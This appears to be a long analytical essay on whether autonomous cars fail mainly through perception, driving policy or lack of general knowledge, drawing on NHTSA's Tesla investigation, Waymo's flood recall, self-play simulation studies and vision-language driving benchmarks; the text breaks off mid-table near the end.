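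Advocates of cameras also point out that people drive with two eyes and no lidar. This shows that visible light carries enough information for ordinary driving, but it also implies that whatever cars lack must lie partly in how they interpret images, which counts against the perception explanation. Human vision is also a modest standard, since people see little in fog or at night. Cost used to be a stronger objection to lidar, but according to the same Chinese column, manufacturers there now fit it to cars costing around 100,000 yuan.

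The best public evidence on the dispute is an American investigation of Tesla. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes of cars using "Full Self-Driving" in poor visibility (ABC News, *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*). In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the final step in its investigations according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

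NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by then, this software did not recognise common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash, and its own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

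Tesla told investors in 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the problem with glare. NHTSA wrote in March that it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about photon counting and that document. By early December the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

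Nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a reliable crash rate, because NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting, and human supervisors must have prevented other crashes by braking in time. The investigation also doesn't compare these cars with similar ones that kept their radar. But radar is at its best detecting objects like a vehicle ahead in glare or fog, so it would plausibly have helped in the crashes where the system lost track of one. The system's failure to recognise poor visibility may matter even more, because people in fog know that they can't see far and can slow down, while a car that doesn't detect the loss of visibility won't respond to it.

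### Perception failures and driving-policy failures

Popov and colleagues compared the effects of failures to see and failures to respond. Their model car is always in one of eight states: fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. They took the timing of changes between states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads, then calculated the chance of a crash over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving.

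Popov and colleagues calculated the chance of a serious accident for a car that always responded correctly to what it detected but sometimes overlooked a hazard at first. The chance was 0.1% when the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and about 0.01% when it overlooked one in 10,000. In other calculations, perception was perfect, but the driving policy, the software that chooses the response, failed at a rate of either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. At the higher rate, the chance of a serious accident reached 1.2%. When they combined the two kinds of failure, the result depended mostly on how often the policy failed with correctly detected hazards, and changes in perception hardly mattered.

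This result depends heavily on its assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that deciding matters more than seeing. Overlooking a hazard is measured as a probability per hazard, while policy failure is measured as a rate over time, so setting the first at 10⁻³ and the second at 10⁻⁵ doesn't make the policy more reliable than perception. Popov and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

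They also assumed that the car eventually detects every hazard it overlooks, and does so before any crash. If the car has to brake for something 50 times an hour, it would overlook about 455 hazards in 9,100 hours at the one-in-1,000 rate. Yet its chance of any accident in that time, serious or minor, is only about 0.2% in the model. Roughly one overlooked hazard in 200,000 would therefore lead to a crash, which seems very optimistic for delays of a second or more.

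Popov and colleagues call their perception error rates "likely very optimistic" by the standards of image-classification benchmarks. The chance of an accident rose roughly in proportion to the error rate, so a car that overlooked one hazard in 100 would have about a 1% chance of a serious accident, close to the result for the worse driving policy. The study is most useful for showing that good perception doesn't make a car safe if its responses are unreliable. It can't show whether perception or responses are weaker in real cars.

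### When the car sees the hazard and misreads it

Many apparent perception errors may be errors of interpretation. Perception involves at least three steps. A signal has to reach the sensor, and the software has to separate an object from its background and then identify it. Fog and dirt interfere with the signal, and better hardware can help. Identifying an object depends heavily on what the software has already learned, and Uber's software struggled with this step when it encountered Elaine Herzberg.

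One way to tell sensor failures from software failures is to show the sensor recording to a careful person. If the person can't find the hazard either, the sensors failed. If the hazard is obvious, the information was there and the software didn't use it. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for both the original and annotated video of the crashes, so its investigators may be able to make this comparison.

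Floodwater is a harder test because its depth is difficult to see. Cameras record the surface and its reflections. Smooth water deflects most lidar and radar signals away from the car, so little comes back, and muddy water hides the road from all three sensors. The car has to infer the depth from indirect evidence. If a stored map shows that the bottom of an underpass lies 60 centimetres below the point where the water begins, the water at the bottom is about 60 centimetres deep, enough to float many cars. People make similar estimates when they see that the kerb has vanished or that water reaches another car's doors, and their mistakes are sometimes fatal.

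On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles because they could do the same on other higher-speed roads.

The car had therefore seen the water but could not tell how deep it was, so the failure was partly in perception and partly in the decision to keep going. A sensor that measured the water's depth would have removed the doubt. Without one, the car has to weigh the risk of driving into deep water against the risk of stopping needlessly, as a driver does with any rare hazard. If losing control in deep water is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop even at a 1% chance that the water is too deep. Stopping on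 a 40 mph road has its own risks, which may be why the software only slowed the car, but the car had enough information to make a safer choice.

As an immediate remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. This did not improve the cars' perception or judgement, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. In November, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service before storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Such a pause keeps the cars out of deep water, but also off every street that stays passable.

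## How well does software drive when it is told exactly what is around it?

A driving simulator keeps an exact record of every car, pedestrian and lane. Researchers can pass that record straight to the driving software and skip perception altogether. The mistakes this perfect-perception driver still makes don't come from poor sensing.

Software with perfect perception still has a good deal to work out. In Gigaflow, a simulator built for very large experiments of this kind, each simulated car receives the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, along with the lanes, road edges and traffic lights. It has no information on where the others are going, how hard they are accelerating or how recklessly they tend to drive.

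Researchers usually score these programs in closed-loop tests, in which the program's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, it ends up too close to the car ahead and has to recover. An open-loop test only compares the program's plan with a recording, so a bad plan doesn't affect what happens next.

### A billion miles without a human example

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving program entirely by self-play, in which copies of the program drove among each other in the Gigaflow simulator and learned by trial and error. One neural network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated town. It was rewarded for reaching its destinations and penalized for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and jerky driving.

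The researchers varied these rewards and penalties at random for each simulated driver. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Up to 5% occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. No driver had access to another's settings, so the network had to learn to cope with bad driving.

The training run used no human driving data and covered 1.6 billion km, about a billion miles or 9,500 years of driving. It took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and would cost under $8,000 at public cloud prices, or less than $5 per million km.

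Half of the system's six million parameters belong to a separate network used only in training. That network is a value function, similar to the sense of how well one is doing that Sutskever thinks people have. It gives low scores to taking a corner too fast or sitting in the path of a moving car. The network that drives needs only the other three million parameters, and Tesla's current car computer has room for roughly 10,000 times as many. So the size of the car's computer, which the LessWrong essay suspected was the main limit, doesn't prevent good driving decisions when the software receives the scene as a short list. If size matters, it is probably for interpreting images or knowing about unusual things.

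Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the driver on three public benchmarks without any further training. All the scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Best earlier program | Gigaflow's driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Artificial towns with staged hazards | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan | Recorded city scenes with simulated traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, with simulated traffic | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

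CARLA's scoring rules penalize running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's don't penalize it. The earlier program in CARLA also had perfect perception and followed hand-written rules, so the nine-point gain over it came from better decisions.

### The collisions that remained

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in the two benchmarks built from real recordings. In nuPlan, the software driver had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of errors in the data, such as another road user appearing inside the car's outline. In four, a simulated pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. In the other two, another vehicle ran a red light.

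In Waymax, the software driver had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. About 104 happened because simulated traffic did something the driver couldn't avoid, such as swerving into it, and 78 because the scene began with a collision already under way. The researchers judged only five to be avoidable and the driver's fault.

The researchers were assessing their own driver's mistakes, and some of their judgments are generous. In CARLA, a fifth of the recorded infractions involved a pedestrian or cyclist darting into the road from the pavement. The researchers treat these as a flaw in the benchmark, because the simulated person never reacts to the car. But a careful human driver tries to anticipate this kind of hazard and slows down before it appears.

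The tests are also short. The Waymax scenes last eight seconds each and total about 98 hours, so the five avoidable collisions amount to one every 20 hours. At the Insurance Institute's crash rate for humans, a typical driver at 30 mph would have about 0.01 police-reported crashes in 98 hours. The comparison is unfair to the software, because any contact counts as a collision and the recordings contain errors. Still, tests this short could never show that the software is as safe as a person.

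The best-known result, 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, comes from a separate test in which 50 copies of the driver shared each map. The researchers set every copy to drive cautiously, removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and padded each vehicle's perceived size by 10 cm on every side. The copies averaged more than 3 million km before colliding or leaving the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with drunk, distracted and impatient people, and with objects that no simulator contains. The 17.5-year figure mainly measures how safely cautious copies of one driver share a road with each other.

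The driver did face some uncertainty. Training added noise to its measurements of its own state and hid part of the map, and the benchmarks made from real recordings contained hidden objects, wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. However, Gigaflow did not model occlusion explicitly, so a car behind a truck could still be on the list. The list also gave every object as a box with a position and a speed, so the driver never had to work out whether a shape was a plastic bag or a dog.

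Perfect perception alone didn't make the network a good driver, either. In one simulated test, an accident forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps (each one decision by one simulated car), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all the cars merged reliably. Many of the harder skills appeared only after 90 million km or more. The experience explanation predicts this pattern. But the network started with no knowledge, so the result is also compatible with LeCun's view that a learner who already understood the world would need far less practice.

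### Driving among people instead of copies

Driving programs that learn only by driving with copies of themselves may develop habits that don't work with other drivers. If the rewards don't penalize it, a program may learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow's designers used nine reward terms to prevent this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced most of that reward design with 30 minutes of recorded human driving.

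They first trained a network to imitate the 30 minutes. This network, the anchor, is a much weaker driver than the final one. They then trained a new network by self-play with an extra penalty for departing from the anchor:

total loss = self-play loss + λ × D(anchor ‖ driver)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the driver's probabilities for each possible action differ from the anchor's in the same situation. The constant λ sets the weight of this difference. Otherwise, the network gained a point for reaching its goal and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. It drove for the equivalent of about 60 years, which took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

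Cornelisse and colleagues tested the driver on 10,000 new nine-second scenes in which all the other road users repeated their recorded movements. It caused a collision in 0.7% of the scenes, compared with 2.1% for a driver trained by self-play alone. A program trained to imitate 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6%, and one trained on only 30 minutes caused them in 12.5%. The program trained on 52 days moved more like the recorded drivers than the self-play driver did, so driving like a human and driving safely are partly separate skills.

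The anchor also made collisions less severe. Of those caused by the pure self-play driver, 23% involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, which brings a serious risk of injury. The share fell to 2% with an anchor, probably one trained on three hours of driving, judging by the collision rate. The pure self-play driver tended to rush and squeeze through narrow gaps, while the anchored one waited for others to pass.

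All these drivers had perfect perception, so better sensors could not explain the differences. The pure self-play driver lacked knowledge of how people drive, and half an hour of examples supplied much of it. Everyday traffic conventions therefore seem to take little data to learn, which is evidence against the view that missing social knowledge is the main obstacle in ordinary traffic. The evidence is weaker for difficult encounters. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored drivers caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. The recorded road users also couldn't react, so the test provides little evidence about negotiation, such as two drivers working out who goes first.

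### Teaching a program that has only sensors

A real car never receives the simulator's record of what is around it, but a perfect-perception driver can help train a driving program that has only sensors. Researchers call this method "learning by cheating". The perfect-perception driver, the teacher, drives in the simulator, which saves what cameras and other sensors on its car would have recorded. A second program, the student, then learns to produce the teacher's actions from the sensor data alone.

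*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that a student's driving depends on whether it could have known what its teacher knew, and not only on how good the teacher is, as researchers had assumed for years. When the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student's images show an empty street, so it learns to brake for no visible reason. The teacher also knows every vehicle's exact speed, so it can safely pass with very little room. A student that copies this with rougher estimates will sometimes hit something.

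Nguyen and colleagues therefore made the teacher ignore road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room when turning across oncoming traffic. They tested the students on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of about 2 km each, and on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres each. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. If each infraction multiplied the factor by 0.7, a program that finished the route with two infractions would score 49, and one with five would score 17.

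| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Teacher limited to what the student can sense | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Next point on the route enters the network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More varied data, radar and a wider camera view | 62 | 95.2 |
| *The limited teacher itself* | *73* | *96.8* |

The student in the second row had the same sensors, network and amount of training data as the one in the first, and the teacher's score did not change. So more than 11 points of the 50-point gap between the original student and its teacher came from training on mismatched demonstrations.

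The next two changes didn't improve the student's perception either. The student had been steering straight at the next point on its route, even when traffic or an obstacle was in the way, and it failed to plan a usable path when that point lay behind it in a roundabout. This happened in clear weather, on open roads with little traffic, where nothing was hard to see. Without these comparisons, a researcher could easily have blamed the whole gap on perception.

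#### Which sensors helped?

Nguyen and colleagues also trained versions of the student with different sensors:

| Student's sensors | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras all round | 43 | 91.6 |
| Cameras and lidar | 52 | 94.7 |
| Cameras and radar | 52 | 94.2 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 54 | 95.0 |
| Cameras covering only 140° ahead, lidar and radar | 57 | 94.7 |
| The same, with a larger image network | 62 | 95.2 |

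Adding either lidar or radar raised the longer-route score by about nine points, and adding both raised it little further. Scores varied by up to seven points between copies trained in the same way, so the test doesn't establish which sensor helps more. The result doesn't support Musk's worry that extra sensors confuse the software, but it comes from simulated sensors, which don't reproduce every effect of real fog, spray and dirt. The larger image network added five points with no new sensor, probably by making better use of data the student already had.

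#### An unfamiliar town

The student did far worse on long routes through a town it had never driven in. These routes average 12.4 km and include about 100 staged situations each, so Nguyen and colleagues used a score that adjusts for distance. The student scored 4.0 and the original rule-based teacher scored 58.5.

When the researchers let the student train in that town too, its score rose to 14.7, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap. The teacher also has the large advantage of receiving the exact road layout and the position of every road user. A Waymo car carries a detailed map, so it would know the road layout better than this student did. Even with perfect information, the teacher completed only 83% of the distance on average and committed infractions on the way.

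#### The score of a program that sees nothing

Tests on real recordings can make seeing look less important than it is. Nguyen and colleagues report results for a simple network that receives the car's own status, such as its speed, but no images. On a Waymo test made up of rare, safety-critical moments, this network scored 7.31, their best camera-based student model 7.76, and human drivers 8.10. On NAVSIM v1, which checks a planned path over four seconds, the scores were 65.6, 86.4 and 94.5, respectively.

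A blind program can do this well because a car's path over the next few seconds depends heavily on its current motion. NAVSIM v2 also starts the car from slightly wrong positions, and there the blind network scored only 12.7, compared with 31.4 for the student and 51.3 for a planner with perfect perception. A good score on a short open-loop test is therefore poor evidence that a program can see, and a small gain from better cameras on such a test doesn't show that perception matters little.

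### How one mistake leads to another

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining 11-point gap between student and teacher largely to compounding errors. A student trained purely by imitation has seen the road only from the teacher's positions, near the middle of the lane and at a sensible speed. If it drifts towards the kerb, it faces a situation it never saw in training, makes a worse choice and drifts further.

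Suppose a student makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would average 0.06 bad decisions in a one-minute drive. If every decision after the first mistake were also bad, it would average about 18. For a small error rate ε and T decisions, these averages are roughly εT and εT²/2, so the penalty for not recovering grows with the length of the drive. This fits the student's results, which nearly match its teacher's over 150 metres and fall behind over 2 km. But longer routes also offer more chances to misperceive something, so these results alone don't prove that compounding mistakes are the cause.

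Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, tested the cause more directly. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws each car's view as simple boxes, lines and coloured lights. They first used self-play to train a teacher model with perfect perception. A student model then drove every car from the drawn images, while the teacher worked out at each moment the path it would have taken from where the student had ended up. The student was therefore trained to recover from its own mistakes.

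Rowe and colleagues adapted the student to real cameras by retraining only the part that reads images, leaving the planning part unchanged. They used pairs of real photographs and drawings of the same scenes, and adjusted the network until both produced the same internal description. They then ran closed-loop tests of the student in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets in photographic detail.

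| Version of the Gigapixel student | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 33.2 |
| Student drives only one car, among recorded traffic | 30.1 |
| Student only imitates the teacher and never practises recovering | 18.6 |
| Retraining skips the step that matches internal descriptions | 18.5 |

The teacher and the planned use of real cameras are the same in every row. Removing practice at recovery and translating real images poorly each lowered performance by nearly 15 points, so training and perception mattered about equally, at least in this experiment.

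The same network scored 20.7 when it imitated human drivers instead. A more elaborate network reached 38.5 with Gigapixel and 35.7 with human examples, so Gigapixel helped the stronger design much less. The human-taught version of that network did better on the most hostile scenes, scoring 32.5 against 21.6. It drove fast enough to outrun other cars trying to cause a crash, while the Gigapixel version gave way and often got stuck. Over the whole test, however, the human-taught version crashed at an average of 5.3 metres per second, against 1.9 for the Gigapixel version. This is the same tradeoff between crashes and range. Even the best version completed only about half of its route on average.

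### The same training with and without cameras

Comparing a teacher with a student can't show how much worse software drives when it has to work from camera images, because the two differ in too many other ways. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training three drivers with the same self-play method for the same 50 billion steps. One received the full list of nearby objects. Another received the list without details that a camera can't directly supply, mainly other road users' speeds. The third, called Alberti, received only drawings from four simulated cameras of 96 by 54 pixels each.

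| | Full list | List without speeds | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training towns, medium traffic** | | | |
| At-fault collision rate | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Red-light violation rate | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Distance per infraction | 33.5 km | 27.0 km | 11.6 km |
| **Real road layouts, full traffic** | | | |
| At-fault collision rate | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Destinations reached | 72% | 59% | 86% |

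In the towns where all three had trained, using cameras instead of the list without speeds raised the collision rate by about 60% and the rate of running red lights about sixfold. Yin and colleagues suggest that the red-light rate rose because a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels, a problem that a sharper camera would reduce.

On layouts taken from Waymo's recordings, the camera driver did best. Yin and colleagues explain that a drawn street looks much the same everywhere, while the exact distances and speeds in a list differ between artificial towns and real ones. A network can come to depend on precise numbers that change in a new place, so its performance with perfect information isn't always an upper limit on what the same method could achieve with sensors. The Patronus project assumed such a limit for its own planner.

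The camera driver also learned to be careful about what it couldn't see. Yin and colleagues placed the drivers near blind corners, some of which hid an oncoming vehicle. The camera driver approached every corner slowly, while the driver with the full list sped up when the list showed no vehicle there. Nobody programmed the camera driver to slow down for hidden vehicles. It apparently learned from practice that one might appear.

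The simulated driver has learned to slow down wherever its view ends. This is close to what a person does when a ball rolls out from between parked cars, and it supports the view that experience alone can produce such caution. But blind corners are common in every simulated town, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the driver would slow down more because of a ball.

The comparison also understates how much worse software drives when it has to rely on real images. Pictura draws vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as plain boxes, each type in its own colour, without shadows, glare or rain. Software can tell these types apart by colour alone, so the test covers blocked views, distance and low resolution but leaves out most of what makes real images hard to interpret.

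### What the simulators leave out

In simulation, software with perfect perception can now handle merging, unprotected turns and dense traffic extremely well. This supports the perception explanation for ordinary driving, but the software needed an enormous amount of practice. And when such software taught other software that relies on sensors, much of the gap between teacher and student came from the way the student learned.

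The experiments provide much less evidence about the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together come up regularly. The long CARLA routes repeat 38 types of staged situation, and Gigaflow's world consists of roads, lights and boxes that move. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Gigapixel can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. Success in these simulations doesn't show that a driver would cope with situations they leave out.

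Adding scenes such as a flooded road or a burning vehicle would raise the question of what it means to tell a program exactly what is around it. A list of boxes and speeds doesn't include the depth of floodwater or the meaning of a police officer's raised hand. A researcher could add a label such as "burning vehicle", but self-play could teach the program to turn around only if the simulator made fire dangerous, and that knowledge would come from the person who wrote the simulator.

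## Does general knowledge of the world make a car drive better?

A vision-language model (VLM) learns about fires, floods and police officers from text and pictures mostly unrelated to driving. If driverless cars mainly lack general understanding, adding a VLM should improve their driving a lot, mostly in rare scenes.

### How a vision-language model learns to drive

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and produces text. To make it drive, engineers give it the car's camera images and a written summary of its speed, recent path and next turn. They then train it on recorded human driving until it produces a path, a list of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds.

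Waymo's researchers built a simple baseline by further training Google's Gemini Flash on 2,037 recordings of rare scenes (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). The model receives one image combining the views of eight cameras, the car's motion over the past three seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It predicts the car's motion over the next five seconds.

General knowledge is of little use without extra training on driving examples. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, before and after training it on about 50,000 such examples. Its open-loop score for a three-second plan rose from 31.5 to 92.6 out of 100.

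Many of these systems write out their reasoning before giving a path, such as "Cones close the lane ahead, so the car should slow down and move left." Others pass the VLM's internal description of the scene to a separate planner, often a diffusion model, which starts from a random path and refines it in steps. A separate planner makes sense because VLMs are poor at exact numbers, a weakness that *CoT4AD* (Wang, Yu and Tang, 2025) tries to fix.

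### Waymo's fast and slow networks

Waymo's system uses a fast network to fuse the sensor readings and a slower vision-language model (VLM) to interpret rare scenes from camera images. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained the VLM using Gemini and then fine-tuned it on its own driving data. If a vehicle is on fire, for example, the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

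The car runs smaller versions of both networks. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. Waymo says the students keep the teachers' superior performance but gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's knowledge of odd situations the smaller models keep.

In August 2026, Waymo said the VLM contributes "hints", for instance about what a police officer's hand signals mean at a crash site. It said the VLM doesn't drive alone because such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness.

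How much the delay matters depends on the scene. A car doing 25 mph takes nine seconds to cover 100 metres, so a model that needs a second or two to recognise a burning vehicle at that distance leaves plenty of time. The ball between parked cars is harder. Suppose it rolls out two seconds before the child. A car that reacts at once can brake gently, at about 2.2 metres per second squared, and slow to 15 mph by the time the child appears. If the VLM needs one second, the car has to brake twice as hard to reach the same speed, and if it needs two, the child has already appeared before the car can respond. In that case the fast network must have learned that a child may follow a ball, either from driving data or from copying a larger model during training.

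Waymo has measured how safely the whole car drives, but neither post compares cars with and without the VLM or reports how often its hints change the car's path. The low crash rate doesn't show whether the VLM helps, because most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, where the fast network presumably handles most of the driving. The burning vehicle is an example of what the design makes possible. Waymo may well have tested such cases in simulation, but it hasn't published the results.

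### Waymo's test of rare scenes

Researchers outside Waymo can test the idea on scenes Waymo has collected. The WOD-E2E benchmark contains 4,021 recordings of situations such as road works, animals or furniture in the road, and emergency vehicles blocking a lane. Xu and colleagues tried their selection method, which combines a software search with human review, on 6.4 million miles of driving logs and kept only about 0.03% of the miles.

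For each test scene, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths and scored them from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A program earns a path's full rating if it stays close enough to that path. At 25 mph or more, this means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Beyond that, the rating shrinks quickly:

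score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the error divided by the permitted error. After three seconds, a program that is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10 gets 3.2. If it is back within the limits after five seconds, it gets 10 for that moment, and the average of the two scores is 6.6. No scene scores below 4, even if the program turns right where all three rated paths turn left.

| System | Main component | Average score |
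|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | VLM | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion planner | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | VLM | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion planner | 7.78 |
| Poutine | VLM | 7.99 |
| DriveMA, two billion parameters | VLM | 8.06 |

VLMs rank first and second, but the scores are close, and AutoVLA scores only slightly higher than the small image network. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps VLMs benefit from additional driving datasets. However, AutoVLA trained on three datasets and scored lower than HMVLM, which trained only on the benchmark's dataset. Part of Poutine's lead may also come from its last stage of training, which used the benchmark's own score as the reward.

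The most encouraging result for the general-understanding explanation comes from the "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo picked by hand as especially challenging. *DriveMA* (2026) reports a score of 7.25 on them, against 6.65 for UniPlan. This 0.6 gap is about twice the gap over the whole benchmark. General knowledge should help most in such scenes, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

Open-loop scores can mislead, even when people have rated the paths. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) gives examples of dangerous plans that scored a perfect 10. In one, neither the planner's path nor the top-rated path yielded to a cyclist, although the recorded driver did. In another, the planner headed for the edge of the road. The permitted 7.2 metres is also longer than most cars, so a plan that stops on a crossing can score the same as one that stops before it.

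### Models that have never trained for driving

For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unusual scenes, including accidents, closed roads, construction zones and bad weather, and tested existing models on some of them. None of the models had trained on these scenes. Better manoeuvres score higher, and a score between 3 and 5 typically means ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

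Nvidia's Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons in words before it acts, had the highest average score, 5.06. The best driving program without such reasoning scored 3.52. Three general-purpose models with no special training for driving also beat that program: Gemini 3.6 Flash (4.18), GPT-5.6 Luna (4.05) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (3.57). None of the three is its maker's strongest model.

Models trained mostly on text and images from outside driving planned better in strange scenes than programs built to drive, which is some of the best evidence that general knowledge helps. It isn't conclusive, because a network trained on one car's cameras often does worse with another's, so the older driving programs may have failed partly at perception. AutoVLA, a driving model that reasons in words, also scored only 3.13, below two programs that don't. Even Alpamayo 2's average is barely above the range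 for ignoring instructions or driving at the wrong speed.

### One planner, two sources of vision

Comparing whole systems can't show which part made the difference. In *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the same diffusion planner twice, once with a VLM's description of the scene and once with an ordinary vision network's. They tested both on NAVSIM, the short planning test on recorded city driving.

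In most scenes the two versions scored about the same. Among the scenes where their scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the VLM version scored higher in 257 and the vision-only version in 253. The VLM version did better in complicated scenes that were ambiguous or involved a lot of interaction, while the vision-only version did better in simple scenes where road geometry matters most.

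The VLM version averaged 90.8 out of 100. Always picking the better of the two paths would have raised this to 93.6, and a trained selector reached 92.1. Ang and colleagues also built a version that normally relied on the vision network and used the VLM in only about 15% of scenes. It scored 91.0 and took roughly half as long as the VLM version to respond. This supports Waymo's division of labour and suggests that general knowledge adds little in ordinary traffic.

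The VLM's advantage in complicated scenes may come from its vision encoder, the part that processes images, rather than from reasoning. *FROST-Drive* (2026) took only the vision encoders from several VLMs and attached each to a planner without retraining the encoder. On Waymo's rare scenes, these encoders clearly beat ordinary vision networks, including one trained further on driving. Encoders from larger VLMs did better than those from smaller ones.

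Training an encoder on images paired with text probably teaches it to distinguish things that people describe differently, such as a fire engine and a delivery lorry. Whether to call this perception or understanding is partly a matter of definition. But if most of the gain comes from the encoder, a company could get that gain by installing a better image network, without having the car reason about anything.

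### Training on questions and on the future

Wang, Yu and Tang tested three kinds of extra training for a driving model built on a vision-language model (VLM): detecting objects and mapping the road, answering questions about driving scenes, and predicting future camera images. They tested the trained models in closed loop on Bench2Drive's short simulated routes.

| Extra training | Driving score | Successful routes |
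|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 28% |
| Answering questions | 64.4 | 33% |
| Perception | 66.4 | 37% |
| Predicting future images | 72.4 | 45% |
| All three | 80.2 | 55% |

Practice at answering questions helped least, and practice at predicting the future helped most. However, every version contained the same pretrained language model, so removing the practice at answering questions did not remove the general knowledge. Having the finished system write out its reasoning before each path raised its score by only one point, to 81.2.

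Wang and colleagues suspect that predicting images helps because it improves the model's perception, since video contains far more detail than hand-labelled examples. If so, the largest gain in the table supports the perception explanation. Good training can also matter more than a language model. LEAD's camera-only student scored 91.6 on this benchmark without one, although it received points along its route and Wang and colleagues' system received only turn instructions.

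### Does the car follow its own reasoning?

Some tests score perception and reasoning separately by asking questions about driving scenes. In Khalili and Smyth's *AutoDrive-QA* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4V correctly answered 75% of questions about perception, 65% of those about what other road users would do and 68% of those about what the car should do. Human experts got nearly all the perception questions right and more than 95% of the others. GPT-4V is now very old, but its lower score on prediction than on perception is what we would expect if driverless cars fall short because they lack a general understanding of the world. *Drive-P2D* (2026) also labels the causes of wrong answers, which separates mistakes in reasoning from mistakes in perception.

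Answering questions about a scene is different from driving through it. Song and colleagues changed a vision-language model's inputs to test whether its driving depends on what it sees and on the reasoning it writes. They scored its three-second plans in open loop, and in closed loop with other traffic that did not react.

| What the model receives | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
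| Images, its own motion and route; writes its reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Its own motion and route only; no images or reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images from a contradictory scene | 92.4 | 92.3 |
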